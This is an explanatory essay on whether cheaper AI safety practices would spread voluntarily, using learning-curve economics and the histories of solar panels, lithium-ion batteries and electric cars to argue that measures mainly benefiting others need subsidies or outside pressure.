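# Can falling costs alone spread AI safety practices without mandates?

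## What is a learning curve, and when does a lower cost lead to adoption?

An AI safety practice is anything an AI developer does to find or reduce the risks of its models. Examples include testing a model before release, monitoring it in use, publishing the test results and delaying a release. A government can mandate these practices, which means requiring them by law and penalizing developers that don't comply. Mandates may be unnecessary if safety practices spread the way solar panels and batteries did, which were once very expensive but were widely adopted after they became cheap. On this view, developers will voluntarily adopt safety tools once the tools are cheap enough.

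The argument is that costs fall with use and that firms adopt whatever becomes cheap. Research on industrial costs supports the first claim, at least for some kinds of technology. The second holds only when the firm itself gains from adopting, and many safety measures mainly protect other people.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of the cost of building aeroplanes. He conjectured that the cost of a given model from a given plant falls as a power function of the number already built. Later researchers found the same pattern for many other products and called it Wright's law, the experience curve or the learning curve. As Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, put it, unit cost tends to fall by a constant factor every time cumulative production doubles. In symbols:

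c(x) = c₀ (x/x₀)^(−b)

Here x is the number of units made so far, c(x) is the unit cost at that point, and c₀ is the unit cost at x₀. The exponent b determines how quickly cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give a typical reported rate of 20%, or a b of about 0.32. At that rate the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th.

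A cost of 100 then falls to 80 after one doubling, to 33 after five and to about 11 after ten. But each doubling takes twice as many sales as the one before. Starting from 100 units, the first takes another 100 sales and the tenth takes 51,200.

Moore's law is the main alternative to the learning curve. Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and researchers have since extended the idea to costs in general. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) write it as p(t) = p₀e^(μt), where p(t) is the cost at time t, p₀ is the starting cost, and μ is negative for a technology that is improving. They tested it on 53 technologies. The formula doesn't include production, so cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of how much is produced.

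Past data rarely distinguish between the two laws, because cumulative production of most products has grown at a steady percentage rate. Under steady growth, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling of production is also a fixed percentage fall per year. This is why Lafond, Bailey and colleagues found that the two laws gave forecasts of similar quality across 51 products and technologies. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the fall in solar costs since the 1980s at about a factor of 100, but still treats the choice of method as an open question.

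The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters for policy. If Moore's law is correct, a firm can wait for a cheaper product even if nobody buys it in the meantime. Under Wright's law, waiting works only if others buy at the earlier, higher price, because those purchases are what bring the cost down.

It is hard to show that production lowers costs, because lower prices also increase sales and therefore production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, got around this problem with records from the Second World War, when military needs determined what the United States ordered far more than prices did. Orders also rose sharply and then fell, so production experience did not grow in step with time as it usually does. For example, monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped steeply by the following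 spring, yet the hours of labour per vehicle kept falling almost continuously. Using data that included costs for more than 500 military products, the three economists attributed the overall decline in roughly equal parts to accumulated experience and to a separate time trend. Buying early units therefore does push costs down, but the effect varies widely between products, and some of the decline happens regardless.

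### When a firm adopts

Without a mandate or subsidy, a firm adopts a measure when its private benefit exceeds its private cost. The private benefit is what the firm itself gains, such as sales, savings or avoided liability. Benefits to everyone else, called external benefits, don't affect the firm's decision, however large they are. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) explains the logic with a polluting factory. The owner pays for labour and steel, and so uses no more of them than is productive. The harm from the smoke falls on other people, so the owner has no economic incentive to reduce it.

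Suppose that a safety measure costs 10, and that each adoption benefits the adopter by 2 and other people by 50. Adoption would leave society better off by 42, but the firm would lose 8, so it declines. Now suppose the cost follows Wright's law with a learning rate of 20%, meaning that it falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. After seven doublings the measure costs 2.10, still slightly more than the firm's benefit. After eight it costs 1.68, and firms have reason to adopt it even if no law requires them to.

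Production may never reach the eighth doubling, because no firm has a private reason to buy until the cost drops below 2. If nobody buys, cumulative production doesn't grow, and under a pure form of Wright's law the cost stays at 10 indefinitely. The wartime results suggest that part of the decline may come with time alone, but that part could be slow, and a firm can't speed it up.

A public subsidy can make a technology worth buying before it is cheap enough to sell unaided. If one unit exists at the start of the example, the cost falls to the private benefit of 2 at about the 148th unit. Subsidizing the difference on the 147 units after the first costs roughly 125 in total, and those units bring other people benefits of 7,350. After that the subsidy can stop. *FTT:Power* (2012), a model of the world's electricity sector, includes the same dynamic. In it, new technologies need government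 research money and subsidies until they pass a competitiveness threshold, after which sales and learning reinforce each other.

If the private benefit is zero, a lower cost never leads a firm to adopt the measure. Twenty doublings reduce the cost to about 0.12, but a power law never reaches zero, so the measure always costs the firm more than it gains. A subsidy would have to continue for as long as anyone wanted firms to use the measure. This is true whether the benefit to others is 50 or 50,000.

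Firms do not follow this rule exactly. Jaffe and colleagues point to energy-saving technologies that few people use even though they look cost-effective. One reason is that a builder or landlord often pays for the insulation while the tenant pays the heating bill. Another is that buyers need time to learn about a new product, try it and adapt it to their circumstances. So a private benefit larger than the cost does not guarantee that a firm will adopt, or that it will do so promptly. A firm may also adopt at a loss because its managers care about the result, but whether it can keep doing so depends on its investors' patience and on how much rivals gain by not adopting.

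We should also expect too few early buyers because they aren't paid for the benefits they give others. Their purchases show others whether the technology works and give manufacturers experience that competitors may learn from. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that new technology for reducing pollution is "doubly underprovided by markets", because the buyer captures neither the full value of the cleaner air nor the full value of the knowledge. A safety measure that mainly protects people other than the buyer has the same two problems.

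### Which technologies learn fast

The result in this example depends heavily on the learning rate. At 10%, cumulative production would have to double 16 times, growing more than 65,000-fold, before the measure paid for itself. At 5%, it would have to double 32 times, growing more than four billion-fold, so for most purposes the measure would never pay for itself.

McNerney and colleagues propose a simple model to explain these differences. A technology consists of components, and changing any one of them affects d components, including itself. At each step, an engineer picks a component at random, tries new versions of all the components it affects, and keeps them only if their combined cost falls. In the simplest case, with a single component, a successful change halves the cost on average, but the chance of success shrinks as the cost falls. Together these effects produce a power law.

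When d is larger, one trial has to get more things right at once, so it succeeds less often. The exponent is b = 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a component. The learning rate is 50% when γd is 1, about 20% when it is 3, and below 7% when it is 10. Researchers commonly report a rate of about 20%. The model counts attempts at improvement and, as a simplification, treats them as proportional to production. Its most useful result is that the number of components does not affect the long-run rate. The cost of a product with many parts can fall quickly if the parts do not depend much on one another.

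Malhotra and Schmidt's *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020) reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies. It explains the differences by design complexity, in much the same sense as the model, and by how much each installation needs customising. In an interview with Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt said that one test of complexity is whether replacing one component means changing many others. A phone can use a bigger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine will fall apart if its blades are lengthened far enough without changing other parts. Solar panels need little customising and look much the same in India as in Switzerland, whereas the design of a biomass plant depends on its fuel and the renovation of a building depends on the building.

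Simplicity alone is not enough. Schmidt added that the manufacturing process also seems to need some complexity, because every step is a chance to improve something. Making a solar panel takes hundreds of steps, while a stone axe takes perhaps five, so the price of stone axes is unlikely to fall dramatically. A technology's need for customization can also change over time. Early wind turbines came in many designs to suit local winds, but manufacturers later settled on standard platforms with smaller adaptations.

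Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, found faster learning among energy technologies that come in small units, presumably because small units give more opportunities to repeat and correct the work. Unit size is only a rough guide, accounting for about a third of the variation in learning rates. Their exceptions include nuclear power and flue-gas desulphurisation, which removes sulphur from power-station exhaust. Both had negative learning rates, meaning they became more expensive with experience, but they still spread under strong policy support, so adoption evidently doesn't always require falling costs.

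Data on large projects support this. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared final costs with budgets for 11,011 projects of 23 types. Solar farms, which repeat one basic unit, overran by 1% on average, while the Olympic Games overran by 157%. Overruns measure how predictable a project is and only indirectly how fast an industry learns, but modular projects generally had smaller overruns than one-off projects. Software may not resemble solar panels in this respect, since information technology projects, which made up nearly half of the sample, overran by 73% on average. For nuclear plants in the United States, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, estimate a learning rate of −115%, meaning that costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. In China, however,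 Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, found that construction costs halved by the early 2000s and have been largely stable since.

Many technologies combine parts whose costs fall quickly with parts whose costs fall slowly, and over time the slow parts make up most of the total cost. For wind power, for example, Baumgärtner and Farmer found that turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, while the remaining investment cost, which includes installation and permits, has not fallen. Larger turbines cost less for the power they produce but are harder to install. If the trends continue, the researchers expect the cost of wind electricity to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour. They see no such floor for solar, where panels and installation have both become cheaper by about 12% a year. If a technology's cost floor is above the buyer's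 private benefit, more production will never make the purchase worthwhile, just as if the private benefit were zero.

The slow parts may also have to be learnt again in each place. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, argue that factory-made goods such as battery packs become cheaper everywhere as world production grows, whereas procurement and installation tend to become cheaper where people have practised them. They treat this as a defensible but unsettled assumption. If it is right, a latecomer benefits from others' early purchases of equipment but must still pay for much of its own learning in procurement and installation.

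By analogy, the cost of a monitoring program that runs unchanged on every AI model should fall faster than the cost of an investigation that experts have to design anew for each model. A developer that buys both may soon pay almost nothing for the program while still paying the experts as much as before.

### The safety tax and the meaning of "without mandates"

People who work on AI call the private cost in the adoption rule the safety tax, or alignment tax. It is the extra money, time or lost performance that comes with a safe AI system compared with an otherwise equal unsafe one. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways of dealing with it. Developers can pay the tax, perhaps after persuasion or as part of an agreement among themselves, or researchers can reduce it by making safe methods cheaper or better. The hope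 that safety will spread as solar panels did depends on reducing the tax. But even a very small tax remains a reason not to adopt safe methods if the developer gets nothing in return.

"Without mandates" can describe several situations, including having no policy at all and offering a subsidy. In the worked example, the developer with no subsidy weighs a benefit of 2 against a cost of 10 and does nothing. A subsidy of slightly more than 8 reverses the decision, though the developer remains free to refuse and taxpayers bear most of the cost.

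Private gatekeepers, businesses whose cooperation the developer needs, can also apply pressure. An insurer might refuse to cover any developer that lacks the measure, or a large customer might refuse to sign a contract. If the contract is worth more than 8 to the developer, adoption is worthwhile even at the full cost of 10. This pressure doesn't require a law, but it leaves the developer with less choice than a subsidy would. A legal requirement can have the same effect through penalties if the developer expects to lose more than 8 by disobeying, after allowing for the chance that it won't be caught.

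The categories overlap in practice. An insurer may require a safety measure only because courts make its clients pay for the harm they cause, so the private pressure comes from the law. Subsidy is the easiest of these conditions to overlook because it compels nobody. Schmidt told Roberts that the German and Spanish governments, among others, spent heavily to bring solar power to market and so paid for much of the experience that made it cheap. Solar may therefore be a good precedent for spreading a technology without compulsion, but not without public money.

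## Did solar panels spread because they were cheap, or did governments pay to make them cheap?

Governments paid for solar panels before they were cheap. Until well into the 2010s, solar electricity cost more than grid electricity in most places, and most large buyers were public agencies or received government subsidies. Large-scale purchases without subsidies came later, once panels had become cheap. It is harder to say how much of the fall in cost those early payments caused, because some of it might have happened anyway.

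### From satellites to rooftops

Bell Laboratories demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and the American satellite Vanguard 1 carried solar cells into orbit four years later. Satellites need a light power source that requires no refuelling, so space programmes could justify a very high price. On the ground, panels sold to people far from a power line, for uses such as navigation buoys, radio relays and remote houses. These buyers would often otherwise have needed a diesel generator or batteries that someone had to replace. They needed no subsidy, but there were few of them. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik note in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018) that uses on Earth overtook uses in space only around 1980. At that time, panels cost about $29 per watt of capacity to make, in 2015 dollars, and a typical factory made one megawatt of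 panels a year, enough for about 200 household roofs today.

Japan and Germany then enlarged the market. From 1994 the Japanese government paid part of the cost of household systems, about half at first and less as prices fell. By 2004 Japan had more than 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts, of solar capacity. Germany relied on a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for each unit of electricity that a solar owner supplies to the grid. A law passed in 2000 gave new owners about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, more than three times what German households then paid for power. Grid companies had to connect the panels and buy the output, and they recovered the cost through a surcharge on electricity bills. German solar capacity grew from about 0.1 GW in 2000 to more than 30 GW in 2012.

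These policies involved some compulsion. Grid companies had to comply with the feed-in tariff, although households could ignore it. Many American states also adopted renewable portfolio standards, which require utilities to get a set share of their electricity from renewable sources. So both subsidies and mandates supported solar's early market, although the mandates applied to utilities rather than to the people who put up panels.

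Chinese manufacturers grew by supplying these foreign buyers. Nahm (2023) argues that China's solar industry began as an export business and that local and provincial governments did the most to start it by investing in factories. After the central government designated solar a strategic industry, local officials could also arrange cheap loans from state-owned banks. China introduced its own national feed-in tariff in 2011. By 2012, a typical factory made 1,000 megawatts of panels a year, up from 13 in 2001, and the cost of a panel had fallen from $4.08 to $1.08 per watt. Over the same period, world solar capacity rose from less than 2 gigawatts to about 100.

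In 2021 China's central government stopped subsidizing new large solar farms, though it still let them sell their power at a fixed price based on the price of coal power. World solar capacity passed 2,000 GW in 2024. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average panel price fell from about $100 per watt in 1975 to about $0.25 in 2025, in 2024 dollars.

### What made panels cheaper

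To find out which changes saved the most money, Kavlak and colleagues wrote an equation for a panel's cost per watt. It adds up the costs of silicon, other materials and running the factory, then divides by the power the panel produces, with an allowance for faulty units. They filled it in for 1980, 2001 and 2012. Over that period, the share of sunlight that panels converted to electricity rose from 8% to 15%, and silicon wafers became less than half as thick. The higher efficiency alone accounts for almost a quarter of the total fall in cost.

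After 2001, larger factories produced the biggest saving, almost 40% of the decline in cost. In the equation, a factory with ten times the output spends about 46% less per panel on labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment.

The three researchers sorted the savings by cause, attributing higher efficiency and thinner wafers to research, and the drop in faulty units to routine factory experience. Policies that enlarge the market can lower costs through larger factories, factory experience and the research that companies fund because they expect to sell more. If half of the research was private and as productive as public research, market-building policies account for about 60% of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012. MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* attributes roughly 30% to government-funded research. If private research had no effect, which Kavlak and her co-authors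 consider unlikely, the share for market-building policies drops to about a third.

The 60% estimate also treats all of the scale, experience and private research as results of policy. Off-grid customers would have bought some panels without policy, so the estimate is probably too high, especially for the 1980s. Estimates also depend on the method used. An earlier study by Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the decline between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, while Kavlak and colleagues attributed only 8% to them.

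Some of the improvement came from other industries. Until the mid-2000s, panel makers mostly used silicon that computer-chip manufacturers had rejected, and they borrowed the chip industry's methods for growing and slicing crystals. Kavlak and her co-authors estimate that developments outside the solar industry account for at most 23% of the fall in cost. pv magazine describes a later MIT study that identified 81 innovations affecting the cost of solar systems since 1970, most of them from outside the solar sector. The two findings are compatible because a count of innovations doesn't measure how much each one saved. They suggest that part of the decline didn't depend on solar subsidies, although a solar industry had to exist to use the inventions.

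The evidence that subsidies worked is more direct for China. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues compared cities that subsidized solar with similar cities that never did, then used a model of the Chinese economy to estimate the national effect. They attribute 40–50% of the changes in solar innovation, prices and revenues to the local subsidies. The benefits to Chinese citizens exceeded the cost by 65%, excluding environmental gains. Subsidies for innovation gave the best value. Subsidies to buyers can also encourage innovation, and Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, used a model of competition among panel makers to study this.

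Baumgärtner and Farmer think people exaggerate China's role in making solar power cheap. By their estimate, solar electricity is about 10,000 times cheaper than in 1957. Costs fell by a factor of about 1,000 before 2005, when China had barely entered the market, and have fallen by a factor of 10 since. They credit China with about half of the fall since 2005 and conclude that China accounts for only 0.05% of the total fall.

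That percentage is misleading because it measures the decline in dollars. If a product's price falls from $10,000 to $10 and then to $1, the second step is less than 0.1% of the total saving, but it may determine whether ordinary people can buy it. Baumgärtner and Farmer also report that Chinese panels cost about a sixth as much as panels in protected markets such as Japan. On a scale where every tenfold fall counts equally, a sixfold fall is about a fifth of the decline since 1957. It also came when solar was starting to compete with the grid.

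### Why wind power has a cost floor

Public support doesn't lower costs equally for every technology. Germany's feed-in tariff and subsidies in many other countries supported both wind and solar, yet the cost of solar fell much more. In 1980 solar power cost more than ten times as much as wind power, but it is now slightly cheaper on average.

Baumgärtner and Farmer traced the difference to installation. They collected about 20,000 data points on national costs, covering 65 countries for solar and 68 for onshore wind, with some records going back 70 years. They separated the cost of the panel or turbine from the other costs of building the plant, such as foundations, wiring, labour and permits. For solar, the 12% annual decline covers both parts, although the data on installation-side costs start only in 2000.

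The fall in non-panel costs has been essential. In 2023, panels cost about $260 per kilowatt, and the rest of a solar plant cost between $300 and $900, depending on the country. At those prices, even free panels would cut the cost of building a plant by only 22–46%.

Wind's installation-side costs have shown no lasting decline in almost three decades, so wind power has a cost floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 in 2050 and solar power about $8. If costs depend on production and solar's growth slows, as it eventually must, their solar forecast rises to $12–15, still far below wind's floor.

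Baumgärtner and Farmer also find that when a country's installation-side costs are unusually high, they tend to move back towards the world average over about five to seven years. They suggest that this is because knowledge spreads across borders. If so, countries that adopt late benefit from earlier subsidies abroad in installation as well as in equipment, though with a delay.

### Would panels have become cheap anyway?

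Solar's own record can't settle this, because costs fell while production grew and each could have caused the other. The economist William Nordhaus showed how misleading such a record can be. In his model, which Lafond and colleagues set out in their study of wartime production, cost falls at a rate a each year regardless of production, and experience lowers it further according to the learning-curve exponent b. Demand grows at a rate d each year, and each 1% fall in price raises it by a further ε%. If production grows steadily, a researcher who plots cost against cumulative production on logarithmic scales will find a line with this slope:

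β = −(a + bd) / (aε + d)

Suppose that experience has no effect, so b is zero, while cost falls by 5% a year on its own, demand grows by 10% a year, and ε is 2. The slope is then −0.25, which looks like a learning rate of 16%. A government that subsidized purchases because of this apparent learning curve would not make the cost fall any faster.

The wartime records largely avoid the problem, because orders depended little on price. For each set of records, Lafond and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in cost came with experience and how much with time alone. They concluded that the overall split was roughly even, though it varied somewhat between records. The learning rates below show the effect of experience after allowing for time.

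| Wartime records | Share of the decline due to time | Learning rate from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 33% | 14% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 60% | 4% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 54% | 7% |

A standard learning curve that ignores time gives the familiar 20% learning rate for labour hours. A government that used this rate to plan a subsidy would overestimate the subsidy's effect.

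The estimates have weaknesses. When the researchers let each branch of the War Department have its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, though the data were too imprecise to rule out the original result. They also had no monthly figures on research for each product, so some of the effect they attributed to experience could have come from research that grew alongside production. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, whereas solar manufacturers kept changing theirs.

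Other researchers give time a larger role. Lafond and colleagues, in their earlier work on forecasting, cite Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee, who found that technologies can improve a great deal before anyone produces them commercially. They also cite work by Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents per year, did not grow exponentially. If that pattern is general, the learning curve appears mostly because production usually increases over time.

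Another challenge comes from a study of the Boeing factory in Seattle that built B-17 bombers. Kazuhiro Mishina found that productivity there stopped improving when production slowed, which suggests that current output matters more than the total built so far. Lafond and colleagues did not find this pattern in their much larger sample.

These objections count against the learning curve more than against public support. Someone has to fund research on a technology before anyone sells it, and governments often did so for early solar cells. If current output lowers costs, demand still matters, because a manufacturer won't build a large factory without expecting customers.

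If half of the 12% annual decline in solar panel costs would have happened without any growth in experience, as the wartime average suggests, then costs would have fallen by about 6% a year without that growth. A tenfold reduction would have taken 37 years instead of 18. By this rough calculation, panels would still have become cheap, and governments mainly paid to make that happen much sooner.

### Pakistan's solar boom

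Pakistan's solar imports surged when panels were already cheap and buyers got little public support. Geo News' *Pakistan becomes world's third-largest importer of solar panels* (2026) cites a government report that the country imported 17 GW of panels in 2024, twice as much as the year before. The report attributes the surge to high electricity tariffs.

Most of these panels went to homes, farms and businesses that use the power themselves. Ember, an energy research group, estimates that Pakistan added 27 GW of such capacity between 2023 and 2025 (Norman, 2026, *Pakistan added 27GW of distributed solar in 2023-25 as consumers move off-grid*). Kizhakedath (2026), in *Pakistan Solar Boom Adds 38 GW in Two Years*, cites the same research for a figure of 38 GW, so the exact total is uncertain.

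The government helped somewhat by exempting imported panels from sales tax until 2025 and by offering net metering, which credits owners for surplus power they send to the grid. But net metering probably explains only a small part of the boom. *Pakistan's Solar Boom Reaches 7,000 MW* (Bilal, 2026) reports almost 7 GW of rooftop capacity in June 2026, which appears to include only systems with net metering. If so, Pakistanis installed at least 20 GW without it. The government is now replacing net metering with a less generous scheme.

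Buyers didn't need to care about climate change to want a panel, because it lowered their own electricity bills. In Pakistan, however, part of that saving came from avoiding a share of the grid's fixed costs. Those costs now fall on fewer customers, which could raise their tariffs, according to The Friday Times' *Pakistan’s Solar Boom Is Moving Faster Than Its Power Grid* (2026). Higher tariffs give the remaining customers more reason to buy panels too. People may therefore have adopted solar faster than the benefit to the country as a whole would justify.

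Buyers in Pakistan also may not have paid the full cost of their panels. Chinese factories had far more capacity than they could use, and some sold at a loss. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) describes new Chinese standards on energy use and cost accounting that aim to stop below-cost sales. Until then, the manufacturers' investors and lenders were in effect subsidizing customers abroad. Pakistan also benefited from earlier subsidies that had helped make panels cheap. Its boom is good evidence that people buy panels without much support once the price is low, but it doesn't show that the price would have fallen that far without support.

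### What happened when governments cut support

The largest test is in China, which ended the fixed price for new solar projects in 2025. Projects connected from June onwards have to sell their power on the market and compete in auctions for any price guarantee. Developers hurried to finish before the deadline and connected about 93 GW in May alone, more solar than most countries have ever built.

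China's installations then fell from 240 GW in the first nine months of 2025 to 111 GW in the same months of 2026, according to official figures in *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026). The rush before the deadline exaggerates the fall because it brought forward some projects that would have been built later. But the 2026 figure is still well below the roughly 161 GW that China added in the same months of 2024, before the rush.

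Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) attributes the decline to the loss of fixed payments and a midday glut of power. Solar farms in the same region produce most of their power during the same hours, so each new one lowers the price that all of them receive. A fixed payment protects the owner from this effect. Without one, an owner may lose money even on very cheap panels, so lower earnings discourage buyers just as higher costs would.

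Solar installations are falling sharply in China, but the world is still adding a lot of solar. The research firm BloombergNEF, whose figures for China are higher than the official ones, expects China to add 243 GW in 2026, down from 383 GW in 2025. It expects the rest of the world to add about 313 GW, more than the entire world added in 2022. Many of those countries still support solar in some form, so the 313 GW can't be counted as unsubsidized demand.

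The United States has not yet provided a clear test. In July 2025 Congress ended the tax credit for homeowners who buy solar systems, effective at the end of that year. Solar farms can keep theirs if they start construction by July 2026 or begin operating by the end of 2027, so many of the farms that open in 2026 or later will still receive the subsidy.

The federal government has also made solar harder and more expensive to build. *Federal permitting red tape puts 30% of US solar pipeline at risk* (Willis, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that federal scrutiny threatens 92 GW of renewable energy projects, worth more than $121 billion. According to Joule Post, American panel prices rose 35.1% in the three months before new import measures took effect in December 2026, while prices in Europe fell. If American installations drop sharply, it will be hard to separate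 the effect of losing the tax credit from the effects of permits and trade barriers.

Solar power has therefore spread through falling costs alone only in roughly the 2020s, and only in places where owners save or earn enough from the electricity to cover the cost. In the 1990s and 2000s, subsidies and purchase requirements created most of the market that allowed manufacturers to grow. Those subsidies could be temporary because a solar panel has always produced electricity that its owner wants.

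## What did batteries and electric cars need besides lower prices?

Lithium-ion batteries began to get cheaper as production grew, without a mandate or purchase subsidy, because makers of portable electronics wanted lighter batteries and could afford expensive ones. Electric cars came later and relied much more on governments. Most drivers could buy a cheaper petrol car, so someone had to cover the difference in price. Someone also had to build chargers.

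### The first customers

Governments paid for much of the early battery research. After the oil crisis of 1973–74, publicly funded laboratories in the United States, Europe and Japan built the first prototypes, hoping to power cars and store renewable electricity. But according to the International Energy Agency's history *The rise of lithium-ion batteries* (2026), the first paying customers were makers of portable electronics, whose products sold for enough to cover the cost of the batteries.

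The first product to use the new lithium-ion battery was a Sony camcorder. People carried camcorders while filming, and TechSpot's *Sony Handycam CCD-TR1* explains that the nickel-cadmium batteries of the time were heavy and ran down quickly. According to Sony's own comparison, reported in Pen Based Computing's *Sony Expands Line-Up of Lithium-Ion Batteries*, lithium-ion batteries were about 30% smaller and 35% lighter for the same capacity.

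In 1991 lithium-ion cells cost about $7,500 per kilowatt-hour, in 2018 dollars, according to Our World in Data's *The price of batteries has declined by 97%* (2021). A small camcorder battery stores about a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour, so its cells would have cost roughly $75. The 40-kilowatt-hour battery of a Nissan Leaf, a fairly small electric car, would have cost $300,000. The entire market that year was 130 kilowatt-hours, so the first step of the learning curve cost buyers worldwide only about $1 million.

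Laptops, phones and music players followed. Between 2000 and 2010, battery demand grew more than tenfold and cell prices fell by around 80%. Few people owned an electric car in 2010, so electronics buyers paid for most of the production experience that battery makers gained that decade.

A product can therefore get through the expensive early part of its learning curve without subsidized buyers if some group wants it enough to pay the early price. Solar panels had too few such buyers to bring the price down quickly, but electronics companies could sell to millions of households. An AI safety method that also made a product work better might find early customers in the same way.

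Early customers also influence which qualities improve. Electronics buyers wanted compact batteries, and the energy a litre of cells could store rose from 200 watt-hours in 1991 to more than 700. Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, suggest that demand for qualities other than low price may have slowed the fall in price. If so, batteries designed for the power grid, where size and weight matter less, could become cheaper faster.

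### How fast battery prices fell

The price of a lithium-ion cell fell by about 97% between 1991 and 2018, to $181 per kilowatt-hour. Ziegler and Trancik combined 25 sets of price data and estimated a decline of 13% a year and a learning rate of 20%. For cylindrical cells, the oldest type, the learning rate was 24%. Counting compactness as part of what the buyer gets raises the two learning rates to 27% and 31%.

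Earlier estimates of how much the price falls with each doubling of cumulative production ranged from 14% to 30%, depending on the data and the years covered. A forecast using 30% implies that production has to grow about 90-fold to cut the price to a tenth, compared with about 40,000-fold at 14%.

We can't tell from prices alone how much of the decline came from production. Ziegler and Trancik found that time, cumulative sales and cumulative patents all tracked prices closely. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, tried to isolate the effect of production experience on the cost of electric car batteries by allowing for general technological progress, factory size, material costs and experience in assembling cars. They estimated a learning rate of 9.2%, less than half the simple estimate, which is roughly what we would expect from the wartime records.

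Research accounts for a large part of the rest. The MIT Climate Portal quotes Ziegler as saying that research was still the biggest contributor to lower costs long after the batteries went on sale. Demand probably prompted some of it, as it did for solar panels.

BloombergNEF tracks the price of complete packs, which include the casing and electronics around the cells. The average price fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher, its head of transport research. At those prices, a 40-kilowatt-hour pack would have cost about $59,000 in 2010 and $4,300 in 2025. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the latest decline to excess factory capacity, intense competition and a shift to cheaper battery chemistry.

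In 2026 the average pack price rose to $117 per kilowatt-hour, only the second annual increase since 2010. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) compares this with a 2025 price of $111, which probably reflects an adjustment for inflation. Packs for cars rose by 2% to $104, while packs for stationary storage rose by 23% to $89. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that demand for storage, American tariffs and new Chinese taxes contributed. Packs cost $88 on average in China, $130 in Europe and $145 in North America, so buyers' access to low prices depends on trade policy as well as manufacturing experience.

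### How governments supported electric cars

Electric cars had some enthusiastic early buyers. Tesla's Roadster, an expensive sports car released in 2008, was aimed at people who wanted its performance. Two years later Nissan introduced the Leaf, the first electric car to sell more than 100,000 units. But to reach a much larger market soon, carmakers had to sell to people for whom an electric car still cost more than the alternative.

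The Chinese government created many of those customers. It bought electric vehicles for public fleets from 2009, introduced subsidies for consumers in 2013 and exempted electric cars from purchase tax in 2014. Sales rose from fewer than 20,000 in 2013 to more than 300,000 in 2016. Large cities made it easier to register an electric car, and from 2018 carmakers had to meet production quotas. The IEA considers creating this large market perhaps the most important thing the government did for the industry, because factories could expand to meet existing demand.

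The subsidies also favoured local manufacturers. From 2015 to 2019 they covered only cars with batteries from approved suppliers, all of them Chinese. SCCEI's *It’s Not Just Subsidies*, a Stanford University brief on research by Barwick and colleagues, credits this condition with helping the battery makers BYD and CATL to gain experience and cut costs faster than foreign rivals. The condition also narrowed consumers' choice of batteries.

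Subsidies are more effective when buying a product also makes it cheaper. In the same economists' model, according to a University of Chicago summary, subsidies alone raise global electric car sales by 29.9%, while subsidies and learning together raise them by 170%. Learning alone would have produced some of the 170%. Barwick and colleagues also found that battery suppliers keep only a minor share of the economic benefits of learning, so they have too little reason to pay for the early, unprofitable units themselves.

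The European Union relied heavily on fleet emission rules, which limit the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells. A manufacturer pays €95 per car for every gram per kilometre above its limit. A company that sold a million cars and exceeded its limit by 10 grams per kilometre would owe €950 million. Electric cars count as zero-emission, so selling some at a loss can be cheaper than paying the fine.

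California set sales quotas, which 11 other states and Washington, D.C. adopted. Electric and other zero-emission cars had to make up 35% of new sales in 2026, rising to 100% in 2035. *Simulating Impacts of Proposed Trump Policy Changes on Electric Vehicle Adoption* (Buckberg, Cole and Stock, 2026) represents the quotas as tradable credits. Each electric car earns one credit, and the seller of a petrol car has to hand in about 0.54 credits at a 35% quota and just over two at the 68% quota for 2030. The price of credits makes petrol cars more expensive and electric cars cheaper until enough people switch.

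Their model also includes chargers. They estimate that ending the federal tax credits for electric cars saves the government $27.4 billion for each percentage point lost from the electric share of new sales in 2030. Ending the much smaller charger credits saves $5.7 billion per point, so the charger credits raised the electric share at about a fifth of the cost. Even a very cheap electric car is of little use to someone who can't charge it, and many of the car credits went to people who would have bought an electric car anyway.

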